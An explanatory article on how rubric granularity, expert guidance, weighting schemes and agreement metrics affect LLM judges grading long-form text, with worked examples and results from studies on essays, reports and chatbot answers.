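# Rubric granularity and expert guidance in LLM-as-judge evaluation of long-form text

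## What rubric granularity and expert guidance mean, and how a judge is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text after training on a great deal of it. An LLM judge is an LLM used to grade text, either by scoring one text or by choosing the better of two. Developers use LLM judges to compare the output of other models because human graders are slow and expensive. Some papers call the judge an "autorater" or "autograder".

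The simplest way to use an LLM judge is to ask it for one score. A longer prompt includes a rubric, which is a written set of criteria for a good text, often with a description of each score level. Rubric granularity is how finely those criteria divide quality, from one overall verdict to dozens of small checks. Expert guidance is whatever subject experts supply to the judge, such as the criteria themselves or a reference answer. Detailed rubrics and expert guidance take time and money to produce, so it matters whether they bring the judge's grades closer to people's grades.

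A pointwise judge scores one text at a time, while a pairwise judge compares two and returns a preference. Some judges also rank longer lists. Pointwise scores also imply a preference for the higher-scoring text, but the two formats have different weaknesses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that features unrelated to the criteria, such as an assertive tone or wordiness, sway pairwise judges more easily, and that pairwise verdicts exaggerate small differences. Pointwise judges often give two texts the same score, which complicates measuring agreement.

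Most tests of LLM judges have used short texts. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, list seven earlier test sets with average text lengths from 94 to 446 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The texts in their own set, LongJudgeBench, average more than 9,000 tokens. Besides its length, a long report is hard to judge because organisation, consistency across sections, and coverage are properties of the whole document. Its paragraphs can be sound but badly ordered. It can give one figure in the introduction and another in the conclusion, and a grader who reads section by section will miss the contradiction. It can also leave out a subtopic without containing a faulty sentence.

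### Three layers of judgement

A grader can give an overall judgement, which is one score or preference for the whole text. It can score dimensions, which are named aspects of quality such as accuracy or organisation. Or it can check rubric items, which are specific requirements that the text either meets or does not. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls these layers holistic, analytic and atomic. It describes the grader of an atomic item as answering "whether" rather than "how much". *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, uses items that are meant to be clear, measurable, independent of one another and limited to testing exactly one thing. Some are negative items, which describe a fault.

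An invented case shows how far the layers can diverge. A city council asks for a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and an LLM judge grades the result. For the overall judgement it gives 4 out of 5. On dimensions it gives 3 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 5 for organisation, a mean of 11/3 = 3.67. Then it works through six items:

| Item | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
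| Recommends one option and gives the main reason | +10 | yes |
| Compares costs over the whole life of a bus | +8 | no |
| Mentions the loss of range in cold weather | +5 | yes |
| Cites a city that has already switched | +4 | yes |
| Says when the present buses are due for replacement | +3 | no |
| Quotes a purchase price without a source | −6 | yes |

A points formula turns these verdicts into a score. The version here comes from Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, a benchmark that pairs research questions with a separate list of items for each:

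score = (sum of wᵢ × mᵢ over all items) / (sum of the positive wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of item i, and mᵢ is 1 if the text meets the item and 0 if it does not. Sharma and colleagues also allow 0.5 for an item that the text partly meets. The bus report scores (10 + 5 + 4 − 6)/30 = 0.43. Because penalties count only in the numerator, a report that met only the negative item would score −6/30 = −0.2.

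On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 is three quarters of the way up and a 3.67 is two thirds. The item score is well under half, and none of the three is the true grade. The six items leave out organisation, the report's best feature, and assign 8 points to a cost comparison whose absence may have barely affected the overall score. The three scores are also weighted differently. For an overall judgement, the model does the weighing internally, where nobody can inspect it. A plain mean weights the dimensions equally, and the points formula uses weights that the rubric's author fixed before seeing any report.

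### Two distinctions from education

*How to Create and Use Rubrics for Formative Assessment and Grading* (Brookhart, 2013) classifies teachers' rubrics in two separate ways. A rubric is holistic if the grader applies all the criteria together and analytic if the grader applies them one at a time. It is also either general, if it suits a family of tasks, or task-specific, if it fits only one. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) applies both distinctions to LLM judges.

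A rubric's granularity is independent of whether it is general or task-specific. Forty items such as "defines its technical terms" or "gives a source for every figure" would make a very fine-grained rubric, yet every one of them would apply equally well to a report on buses or on bridges. A single holistic instruction can also be task-specific, such as "give a 5 only if the report concludes that charging costs are the deciding factor". An experimenter who replaces one general question with thirty task-specific items has therefore changed both granularity and specificity, and a better result could come from either.

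Brookhart insists that a holistic rubric still contains criteria, but many LLM judges that give one overall score are given no criteria and are only asked for a number. Replacing that request with a list of items adds information as well as detail, so a judge that uses a list is more fairly compared with one that has the same criteria but returns a single score. Brookhart prefers analytic and general rubrics mostly because they help students learn. A task-specific rubric gives away the answers, which is a drawback in a classroom but not for an LLM judge. The remaining objection is the work of writing a new rubric for every task.

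### Four changes that all go by the name "finer"

The simplest way to make a rubric finer is to add criteria, such as using ten dimensions instead of three, or thirty items instead of ten. Another way is to make the criteria specific to the task, which doesn't require adding more of them. For example, HealthBench is a set of medical conversations that each have their own list of items.

A different change leaves the rubric alone and alters how the model applies it. The judge can receive all the criteria in one call and return all its verdicts together, or it can receive one criterion per call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main runs because of the halo effect, a habit long known in human graders, whose impression of one quality colours their marks for the others. (Its "whole-rubric" mode also goes by the name holistic, although the judge still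 returns one verdict per criterion.)

The choice changes verdicts. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-32B judged HealthBench items both ways, and all its verdicts on a conversation matched in only 36% of cases. Random variation cannot explain this, since models that repeated the same evaluation agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time. But the 36% figure overstates the problem. The two modes agreed on 88.7% of single items, and a conversation can have up to ten items, any one of which can prevent a complete match. The study also compares the model only with itself, so it doesn't show which mode is closer to human judgment.

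Finally, the judge can look at less text at a time, such as a section, a sentence or a single claim. Which text is split makes a large difference. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a reference answer and a candidate answer and asked whether the candidate was fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. Leaving something out counted as partial support. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers, judges that split the candidate into claims were 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate than judges with one holistic rubric, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. Judges that split the reference instead, and checked whether the candidate covered each piece, were 12 to 21 points more accurate than the holistic judges.

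That advantage comes partly from the design. Zhang made the partial answers by cutting the reference material in half, so checking how much of the reference an answer covers is almost exactly the test needed to identify them. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting the candidate did at least as well as the holistic rubric. Splitting a reference also produces a list of task-specific items, so this kind of granularity overlaps with making criteria specific to the task.

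### What experts can supply

Two of the four main forms of expert guidance are writing the criteria, which determine what the judge looks for, and setting weights, which determine how much each criterion counts. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, the weights run from −5 to +5, and a weight of 4 or 5 in either direction marks a criterion as mandatory. Weights can reverse the ranking of two reports even when they don't change any single verdict.

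Examples show where the line falls between a pass and a fail. They can be a few words inside a criterion ("cites a relevant policy, e.g. a fuel tax") or whole graded texts. Huynh and colleagues gave some of their judges three graded essays, one with a high score, one medium and one low. Reference answers are texts, written or approved by an expert, that the judge compares with the candidate. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), adding a reference raised the average accuracy of pointwise judges across 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%. The rise was smaller for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 together, from 80.0% to 81.7%, perhaps because a stronger model already has more of the information in the reference.

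"Expert" can mean different things, so the word needs checking each time. The people who wrote the criteria for Sharma and colleagues had strong scientific or technical backgrounds, were skilled at designing tasks, and chose topics they were familiar with, but they were not specialists in the subject of each question. A physician who writes items about a drug interaction, by contrast, contributes specialist knowledge of the subject.

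### Measuring agreement

Researchers test a judge by comparing its grades with human grades of the same texts, which is called meta-evaluation. They use several measures for this comparison, and values from different measures are not interchangeable.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people do. Suppose people rank four reports A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D. Four reports make six pairs, and only B and C are in the wrong order, so accuracy is 5/6 = 0.83. Kendall's tau subtracts the number of wrong pairs from the number of right ones before dividing by the total, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Guessing gives about 0.5 on pairwise accuracy and about 0 on tau. Huynh and colleagues chose tau because judges often use a narrower range of scores than people do, or score higher or lower overall, which doesn't affect a measure based on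 order.

The choice of texts to pair also matters. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with the dataset's reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the apparent agreement came from prompts on which every answer was good or every answer was bad. Using the judge to pick the best of four answers would have achieved 21% of the gain that perfect choices offer over random ones.

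Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate on verdicts such as "met" and "not met" for chance. It equals (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an LLM judge and human annotators agreed on 86.7% of verdicts about rubric violations in model responses, with a kappa of 0.71. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 54%, since (0.867 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.71.

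Macro F1 is low for a judge that always gives the most common verdict. For each verdict, precision is how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict, and recall is the share of true cases it identifies. F1 is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the verdicts. Suppose people mark 80 of 100 items as met and a judge marks all 100 as met. Plain agreement is 80%, but F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 1/1.8 = 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.44. Macro F1 also depends on the number of verdicts. When Sharma and colleagues went from three verdicts to two, it rose by nearly 20 points. They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity, but choosing between two verdicts is also easier than choosing among three, and even guessing would score higher.

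Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score. If people give three reports scores of 3, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 4, 3 and 5, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67 points. A lower error is better. If the judge and the people use different scales, the researcher must convert one set of scores before comparing them. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares several scales using a normalised version of this error and the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely the scores themselves match. In most cases, the judge and human scores were closest on a scale from 0 to 5.

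Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of graders, and on ordered scales it treats a three-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. To calculate it, the observed disagreement is divided by the disagreement expected by chance, and the result is subtracted from 1. If the average squared gap between graders is 0.5, and shuffling the scores would give 2.0, alpha is 1 − 0.5/2.0 = 0.75. Alpha is 0 when graders agree no better than chance, and negative when they agree less than chance would predict.

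### Disagreement among people

When graders disagree about quality, a judge cannot agree with all of them. Suppose three graders mark 100 items as met or not met, and they are unanimous on 70 and split two to one on 30. On each split item, the judge can agree with at most two of the three, so its average agreement with individual graders cannot exceed 70% + 30% × 2/3 = 90%. On average, two graders agree with each other on only 70% + 30% × 1/3 = 80% of items.

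Many studies combine the human grades into one label, using the majority or the median. In this example, a judge could score 100% against the majority label, and a score of 88% would seem to beat the 80% agreement between individual people. That comparison would be unfair, because the judge is compared with a label that has lost much of the individual noise, while each person is compared with another noisy individual. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by holding out one person at a time and comparing that person with the median of the rest. It re-examines three published tests of LLM judges on software texts, such as summaries of code. The best judge from each original study scored below the held-out person overall, and three later models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) brought no consistent improvement.

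The human ceiling in those tests varied widely by criterion. Human alpha was 0.75 for whether a code summary has adequate content, 0.52 for whether it is concise, and 0.23 for whether code is readable. An LLM judge with an alpha of 0.5 would therefore fall well short of human agreement on adequacy but exceed it on readability. Looking only at disputed texts also distorts the comparison, because researchers pick those texts for the panel's disagreement, which is bound to make the panel look bad. When He and colleagues replaced the judge with a human grader on disputed code summaries, the human appeared to outperform the panel just as GPT-4-turbo had. The same reasoning applies to long reports, though the figures may not, since these texts are short.

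Other tests also show that how well a judge matches human labels depends on how much people agree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a set of conversations, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. The LLM judge matched the most common label far better on turns where people agreed. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge's kappa of 0.71 was close to the 0.76 between pairs of human annotators.

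The ceiling can also depend on how finely people grade. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied how people grade the faithfulness of long summaries to their sources. When graders rated whole summaries of short stories, their scores had a standard deviation of 18.5 points out of 100. When graders judged each clause and the researchers averaged the verdicts, the standard deviation was 6.8. For summaries of biomedical papers, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. This is partly because an average of many yes-or-no marks varies less than a single rating, and for the stories, the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier study with different graders. Still, both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order. If finer grading makes people more consistent too, a judge that agrees better with item-level human labels than with overall human scores may simply have an easier target.

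### How ties distort comparisons

Coarse scales produce ties. A single score from 1 to 5 has five possible values, the sum of three such scores has 13, and the six items of the bus report can produce 33 different totals. Moving from an overall judgement to dimensions, and then to items, therefore tends to reduce ties, whether or not it improves the grading.

Suppose people have a clear preference in each of 100 pairs, and a judge with a coarse scale ties on 50 of them and gets 35 of the other 50 right. If ties count as errors, its accuracy is 35%. Adding a random decimal to every score would break the ties, about 25 of them correctly by chance, and raise accuracy to about 60% without making the judge any better at telling good from bad. If each tie earns half a point instead, the score is about 60% with or without the decimals, which correctly reflects that the judge has not improved. Leaving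 ties out gives the original judge its highest score, 70%, because the pairs it failed to decide are not counted. LongJudgeBench counts a tie as an error unless people also tied, so a rubric can gain on that benchmark just by spreading the scores out.

Judges often give tied scores, even on scales with many points. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100, it used about 20 different values and tied on 67% of pairs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), scores bunched near the top of the scale, and agreement with GPT-4's preferences was far higher when ties counted as right than when they counted as wrong. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that moving from a 9-point to a 99-point scale drastically cut ties for most methods that return a single whole-number score. When those methods did not tie,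 they were about as accurate as a method that averages over the model's probability distribution of scores.

Ties can also hide a judge's ability to tell two answers apart. Landesberg compared GPT-5's separate scores for two answers with its direct choice between them on 7,000 pairs. With direct choice, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and agreement, counting each tie as half credit, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Breaking ties at random could not have produced that rise. When the separate scores tied but the reference did not, the direct choice was right 78.5% of the time. A finer rubric might recover such distinctions or might only add noise to the scores, and giving ties half credit helps show which has happened.

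The bias runs the other way when people tie often. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found in *Ties Matter* that experts gave equal scores to between 42% and 53% of pairs of machine translations, frequently because neither had any errors. In their example, people score six texts 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and gives different scores to the texts in all six pairs that people tied. Tau-b, a common version of Kendall's tau, rates the two metrics almost equally, at 0.78 and 0.77, because it gives no credit for a correct tie. Pairwise accuracy that credits correct ties rates them at 14/15 = 0.93 and 9/15 = 0.60.

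That measure would penalize a fine-grained rubric for small score differences between texts that people rate as equal, so Deutsch and colleagues add tie calibration. This step treats two scores as tied when they differ by less than some threshold, and it uses the threshold that gives the best agreement with people. This makes it fairer to compare a judge with 33 possible totals to a judge with five.

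## Explanatory answers: combining scores on named dimensions

A judge that scores accuracy, coverage and organisation separately must still combine those scores into one grade to rank texts. It therefore needs to be tested whether the separate scores contain information that a single overall score misses, and which rule should combine them. Much of the evidence comes from explanatory texts, such as help-desk conversations and answers of a few paragraphs. These are far shorter than reports but, like reports, have no single right wording.

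### Learning the combination from human ratings

In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to combine the scores. They wrote nine questions about conversations in which an assistant helps a user with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Eight covered dimensions such as naturalness, conciseness and the quality of citations, and one asked for overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 answered each question in a separate call, and they recorded the probability it gave to every possible answer, not just its top choice. On conciseness, for example, a conversation might get 10% for a 2, 60% for a 3 and 30% for a 4.

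The network took all nine sets of probabilities and predicted how a particular person would rate the conversation. Some of its parameters applied to everyone and others to a single rater, so it could learn that one person rarely gives a 4 or cares unusually much about citations. For training, 24 professional annotators produced 741 sets of ratings for 250 conversations in which a language model played the user. (RAND, a research institute whose rubric comparison is discussed later, also tuned weights on synthetic data.) Thirteen of the annotators then held 223 real conversations with the assistants and rated them. The table compares predictions of overall satisfaction on these real conversations by root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight.

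| Prediction | Error, in points | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's overall score, untrained | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The average training rating, every time | 0.82 | none |
| GPT-3.5's overall score, trained | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine questions, trained | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| All nine, plus the person's own dimension ratings | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Before training, GPT-3.5's overall score did worse than giving every conversation the same average rating. One reason is that people used the scale differently, so no single score can match all of them. GPT-3.5 was also poor at judging several dimensions. Its scores correlated at only 0.03 with people's ratings of redundancy and 0.06 with their ratings of conciseness.

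The fairest test of the dimensions compares the two versions trained on the same human ratings. Adding eight dimensions raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.35. Removing the rater-specific parameters had about as large an effect, lowering the correlation to 0.20.

The gain also depended on which questions were included. When Hashemi and colleagues left out the question on whether claims had citations, the correlation dropped to 0.08. It was 0.16 without the question on the number of exchanges and 0.19 without the one on whether the assistant cited the best sources. All three are below the 0.21 from the overall score alone, so combining eight questions can give a lower correlation than using one.

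The error figures look too low. Predictions with a correlation of 0.35 leave at least 1 − 0.35² = 88% of the variance in the ratings unexplained, so their error should be at least about √0.88 × 0.82 = 0.77. An error of 0.42 would need a correlation of about 0.86. The two figures can't both describe the same predictions and ratings, and it is more cautious to rely on the correlation.

The last row of the table is the most encouraging for scoring by dimension, because the network predicted people's satisfaction fairly well when given their own ratings on the eight dimensions. The dimensions therefore captured much of what people cared about, and the weakness was in GPT-3.5's scoring of them. Current models are much stronger and would presumably come closer to people's own ratings.

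### Nine features of a long answer

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested a simpler way of combining scores on written answers. The dataset has 1.3 million pairs of answers to about 300,000 questions that need a detailed explanation, with a human preference for each pair. Nearly all the preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. An answer counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other but still got a higher vote score, so the labels reflect popularity with readers more than careful grading.

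From a sample of 5,074 pairs, Jahan and colleagues used 70% to fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = sum of w × (A's score − B's score) over the nine dimensions

| Dimension | Source of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | LLM prompt | 0.59 |
| Completeness | LLM prompt | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | share of content words | 0.17 |
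| Use of examples | LLM prompt | 0.12 |
| Fluency | LLM prompt | 0.09 |
| Factuality | LLM check of single claims | 0.05 |
| Specificity | small specialised model | 0.04 |
| Grammar | grammar checker | −0.04 |
| Relevance | LLM prompt | −0.31 |

The formula matched the human preference on 68.3% of held-out pairs. GPT-4o matched it on 69.4% when asked directly which answer was better, Llama-4 Scout on 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 68.3%. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the test set (15% of the sample is about 760 pairs, but the error counts imply nearly 1,400). A one-point gap is within sampling error at either size.

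A simple formula fitted to some 3,500 human preferences combined the nine dimensions about as well as an LLM does internally. This doesn't mean the formula can replace an LLM judge, because an LLM supplied six of the nine scores. Giving GPT-4o the definitions of all nine dimensions barely helped, raising its accuracy from 69.4% to 69.8%.

The weights are hard to interpret. If answer A is one point better than B on both coherence and completeness, z is about 1.00 and A has a 73% chance of being the preferred answer (ignoring any constant term). If A is also one point more relevant, the chance falls to 67%. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long-winded answers earned high relevance scores without pleasing readers. Another possible cause is overlap between the dimensions, since similar prompts produced the scores for relevance, coherence and completeness. Each weight shows the effect of one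 dimension with the others held fixed. If those scores mostly rise and fall together, the fitted weights can split a shared effect into a large positive part and a negative one, so a negative weight is poor evidence that people dislike relevance. Similarly, the tiny weight on factuality may be due more to voters rarely checking claims than to factuality mattering little in a good answer.

Jahan and colleagues also tested the LLM judges for position and length bias. Swapping the order of the two answers lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama-4, but raised it by 0.5 for GPT-4o. These changes understate the effect of position, because flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. Among the cases where each judge disagreed with people, GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of 419, Gemini in 248 of 432 and Llama-4 in 232 of 431. This suggests a preference for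 longer answers, but the same imbalance could arise without one if people in this sample chose the shorter answer more often.

According to the paper, the linear formula is free of position and length bias, but no test of the formula supports this. The claim about position follows from the design as long as the formula has no constant term, because swapping the answers then only reverses the sign of z. The formula also can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which Gemini did in 15.3% of the sets of three answers where a cycle was possible and GPT-4o in 4.7%. But the formula could still favour long answers if the LLM gives them higher completeness scores because of their length.

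### What averaging can and cannot do

Even without fitted weights, a mean of several scores might beat one score because some of the errors cancel out. How much they cancel depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose a judge gives K scores, each equal to the true quality of the text plus an error. Every error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the mean error adds up K variances of s² and K(K − 1) covariances of rs², then divides by K²:

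[Ks² + K(K − 1)rs²]/K² = s²(r + (1 − r)/K)

If the errors are independent (r = 0), averaging ten criteria cuts the error variance to a tenth of s², the variance for a single criterion. If r = 0.5, averaging ten criteria cuts it only to 0.55s², and no number of criteria can cut it below 0.5s². Ten such criteria reduce the error variance only as much as about 1/0.55 = 1.8 independent ones would.

| Criteria | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
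|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² |
| 3 | 0.33 s² | 0.67 s² | 0.87 s² |
| 10 | 0.10 s² | 0.55 s² | 0.82 s² |
| 30 | 0.03 s² | 0.52 s² | 0.81 s² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 s² | 0.80 s² |

For any r below 1, averaging K criteria achieves a share 1 − 1/K of the largest possible reduction. Three criteria achieve two thirds of it and ten achieve 90%, so going from ten to thirty can add little through averaging alone. If grading is much better with thirty criteria than with ten, the thirty probably contain information that the ten lacked.

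Values of r are hard to find because researchers usually publish correlations between scores, not between errors. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations between 0.45 and 0.74, with a mean of about 0.60, for five criteria applied to 210 attempts at consulting tasks. Some of that correlation is real, since a careful consultant tends to be good at several things at once. Some may be the halo effect, which raises r by spreading one misjudgement across every score. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports far less overlap for summaries. Two judges scored four criteria, and the mean Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of criteria was 0.10 for one judge and 0.06 for the other. Both judges distinguished the criteria about as sharply as experts did.

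The formula assumes that every score measures the same quality and that the errors average out to zero. Averaging can't repair a rubric that omits something people care about or weights it wrongly. Suppose a judge scores two reports without error, and people give accuracy 60% of the weight, coverage 30% and organisation 10%. Report A scores 5, 2 and 2 on these dimensions, and report B scores 3, 4 and 4. People prefer A, by 3.8 to 3.4, but the unweighted mean favours B, by 3.67 to 3.00.

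### Splitting, filtering and weighting for overlap

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, use the same variance formula to argue for a longer rubric with less overlap. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), builds a separate rubric for each question:

1. A model reads the question and eight sample answers and proposes yes-or-no criteria.
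2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, it is too coarse to separate good answers from better ones, and the model splits it into two narrower criteria.
3. One filter removes criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, and another removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected a set number of proposals, normally 15.
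5. The remaining criteria get weights that reduce the influence of overlapping ones.

For the last step, Shen and colleagues estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the criterion scores and use weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. If three criteria have equal variances, and two of them have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is independent, the correlated two get weights of 1/√1.8 ≈ 0.75 each and the third gets 1. The correlated pair then counts as about 1.5 criteria instead of 2. But when criteria with equal variances are all equally correlated, the method gives them equal weights, and the floor in the averaging formula does not change.

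Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on two sets of answer pairs, JudgeBench and PPE. JudgeBench contains difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and they used the 350 pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both answers. PPE has about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers. The figures are the percentage of pairs each judge got right.

| Criteria given to the judge | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
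|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written once, from the question | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written once, with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights set by an LLM | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Both judges scored 10 to 16 points lower with criteria that a model wrote from the question alone than with no criteria. RRD beat the judge without criteria in every column. For GPT-4o, most of the improvement came from better criteria. With equal weights, they added 14.4 points on JudgeBench and 4.1 on PPE, and adjusting the weights for overlap added another 3.3 and 2.5. For Llama, the weights mattered at least as much as the criteria. Each added 3.7 points on JudgeBench, while on PPE the criteria added 1.3 and the weights 2.7.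 A gain of 3.3 points on JudgeBench is only about a dozen pairs, but similar gains on the much larger PPE make the effect of the weights more credible.

The biggest gain, GPT-4o's rise from 55.6% to 73.3% on JudgeBench, depended heavily on the sample answers, half of which came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples, accuracy reached only 62.3%. Many JudgeBench questions have a single right answer, so criteria based on a second strong model's answers probably worked partly as reference answers. A finer rubric written without that model's answers would have helped much less.

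One of Shen and colleagues' examples shows how splitting can distort a rubric. A user asks for a sales email that is as short as possible. The initial seven criteria include a 100-word limit. The final thirty have no word limit and only one criterion about brevity, while most of the others reward extra content such as case studies, statistics, an analogy or a list of technical tools. Two criteria reward mentioning search rankings, despite the filter for overlap. With equal weights, the rubric would favour a long email.

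RRD's results may not apply to reports, because most of the answers in these two test sets are short. On JudgeBench, RRD produced rubrics that averaged about twenty criteria. A rubric of that size can cover a chatbot answer in detail but would leave much of a long report unchecked.

### Equal and learned weights

Other comparisons differ on how much the weights matter. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has an LLM compare criteria two at a time for importance and derives weights from its choices. These weights raised accuracy on human preferences by up to 5.79% over equal weights. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the combining rule. Replacing model-assigned importance weights with Shen and colleagues' overlap weights lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.3 points with another. In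 Shen and colleagues' own tests, the same change raised accuracy by about a point, an effect small enough that it could easily depend on the rubric.

Fitting weights to human labels has a clearer advantage over letting the judge weigh the attributes itself. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had LLM judges score answers on many attributes and picked the six that best predicted people's choices. It then compared listing those six in the judge's prompt with fitting a weight to each score. With the same attributes and training labels, the fitted weights were 1.75 to 2.80 points more accurate across three judges. This is consistent with GPT-4o's tiny gain from reading the definitions of Jahan and colleagues' nine dimensions. An LLM told what to look for does not necessarily weigh it as people do. However, fitted weights need human labels, and labels from Reddit votes would produce weights that reflect Reddit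 voters' preferences.

Criteria with equal weights can also have unequal effects on the total score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for texts that meet it minus the average for texts that don't. Suppose a judge marks "gives a source" as met in 95% of the texts that give one and 15% of those that don't, a gain of 0.80. For "is persuasive", the rates are 70% and 50%, a gain of 0.20. With equal weights, giving a source raises the expected total four times as much as being persuasive.

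Correcting this imbalance can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, the share of answer groups that a Mistral-7B judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores, so a criterion that the judge can barely assess may be better left with little influence. However, they defined the correct ranking by how many criteria each answer meets, so the experiment can't show which weights would bring the total closer to people's overall judgement.

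## Student essays: one overall grade or a grade for each trait

Student essays are useful for testing rubric granularity because people have graded the same essays both overall and on separate traits (the usual word for dimensions in essay scoring). Huynh and colleagues used such essays to compare five ways of asking GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B for grades.

The essays come from ASAP, a collection released for a 2012 scoring competition. Trained graders gave each essay one overall grade. For a later dataset, ASAP++, other people graded the same essays trait by trait. Huynh and colleagues used three of the eight writing tasks. In task 1, 8th-grade students argue for an opinion, and the ASAP++ graders scored five traits. In tasks 4 and 6, 10th-grade students answer a question about a passage, and the ASAP++ graders scored four traits.

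For an overall grade, the judge received the original rubric with either its full set of 10 to 18 graded examples or just three. For trait grades, it graded all the traits in one call or each trait in a separate call. The "edited" version kept the separate calls and added three graded essays and background on the task. The table gives Kendall's tau between judge and human grades; in the last three columns, tau is averaged over the traits.

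| Judge and task | Overall, all examples | Overall, three examples | Traits, one call | Traits, separate calls | Traits, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, task 1 | 0.437 | 0.387 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4o, task 4 | 0.695 | 0.687 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o, task 6 | 0.629 | 0.644 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Llama, task 1 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Llama, task 4 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
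| Llama, task 6 | 0.666 | 0.680 | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

Editing helped GPT-4o on all 13 traits when compared with plain separate calls. The gains were largest on task 1, where Llama gained nothing:

| Trait, task 1 | GPT-4o, separate | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, separate | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
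| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

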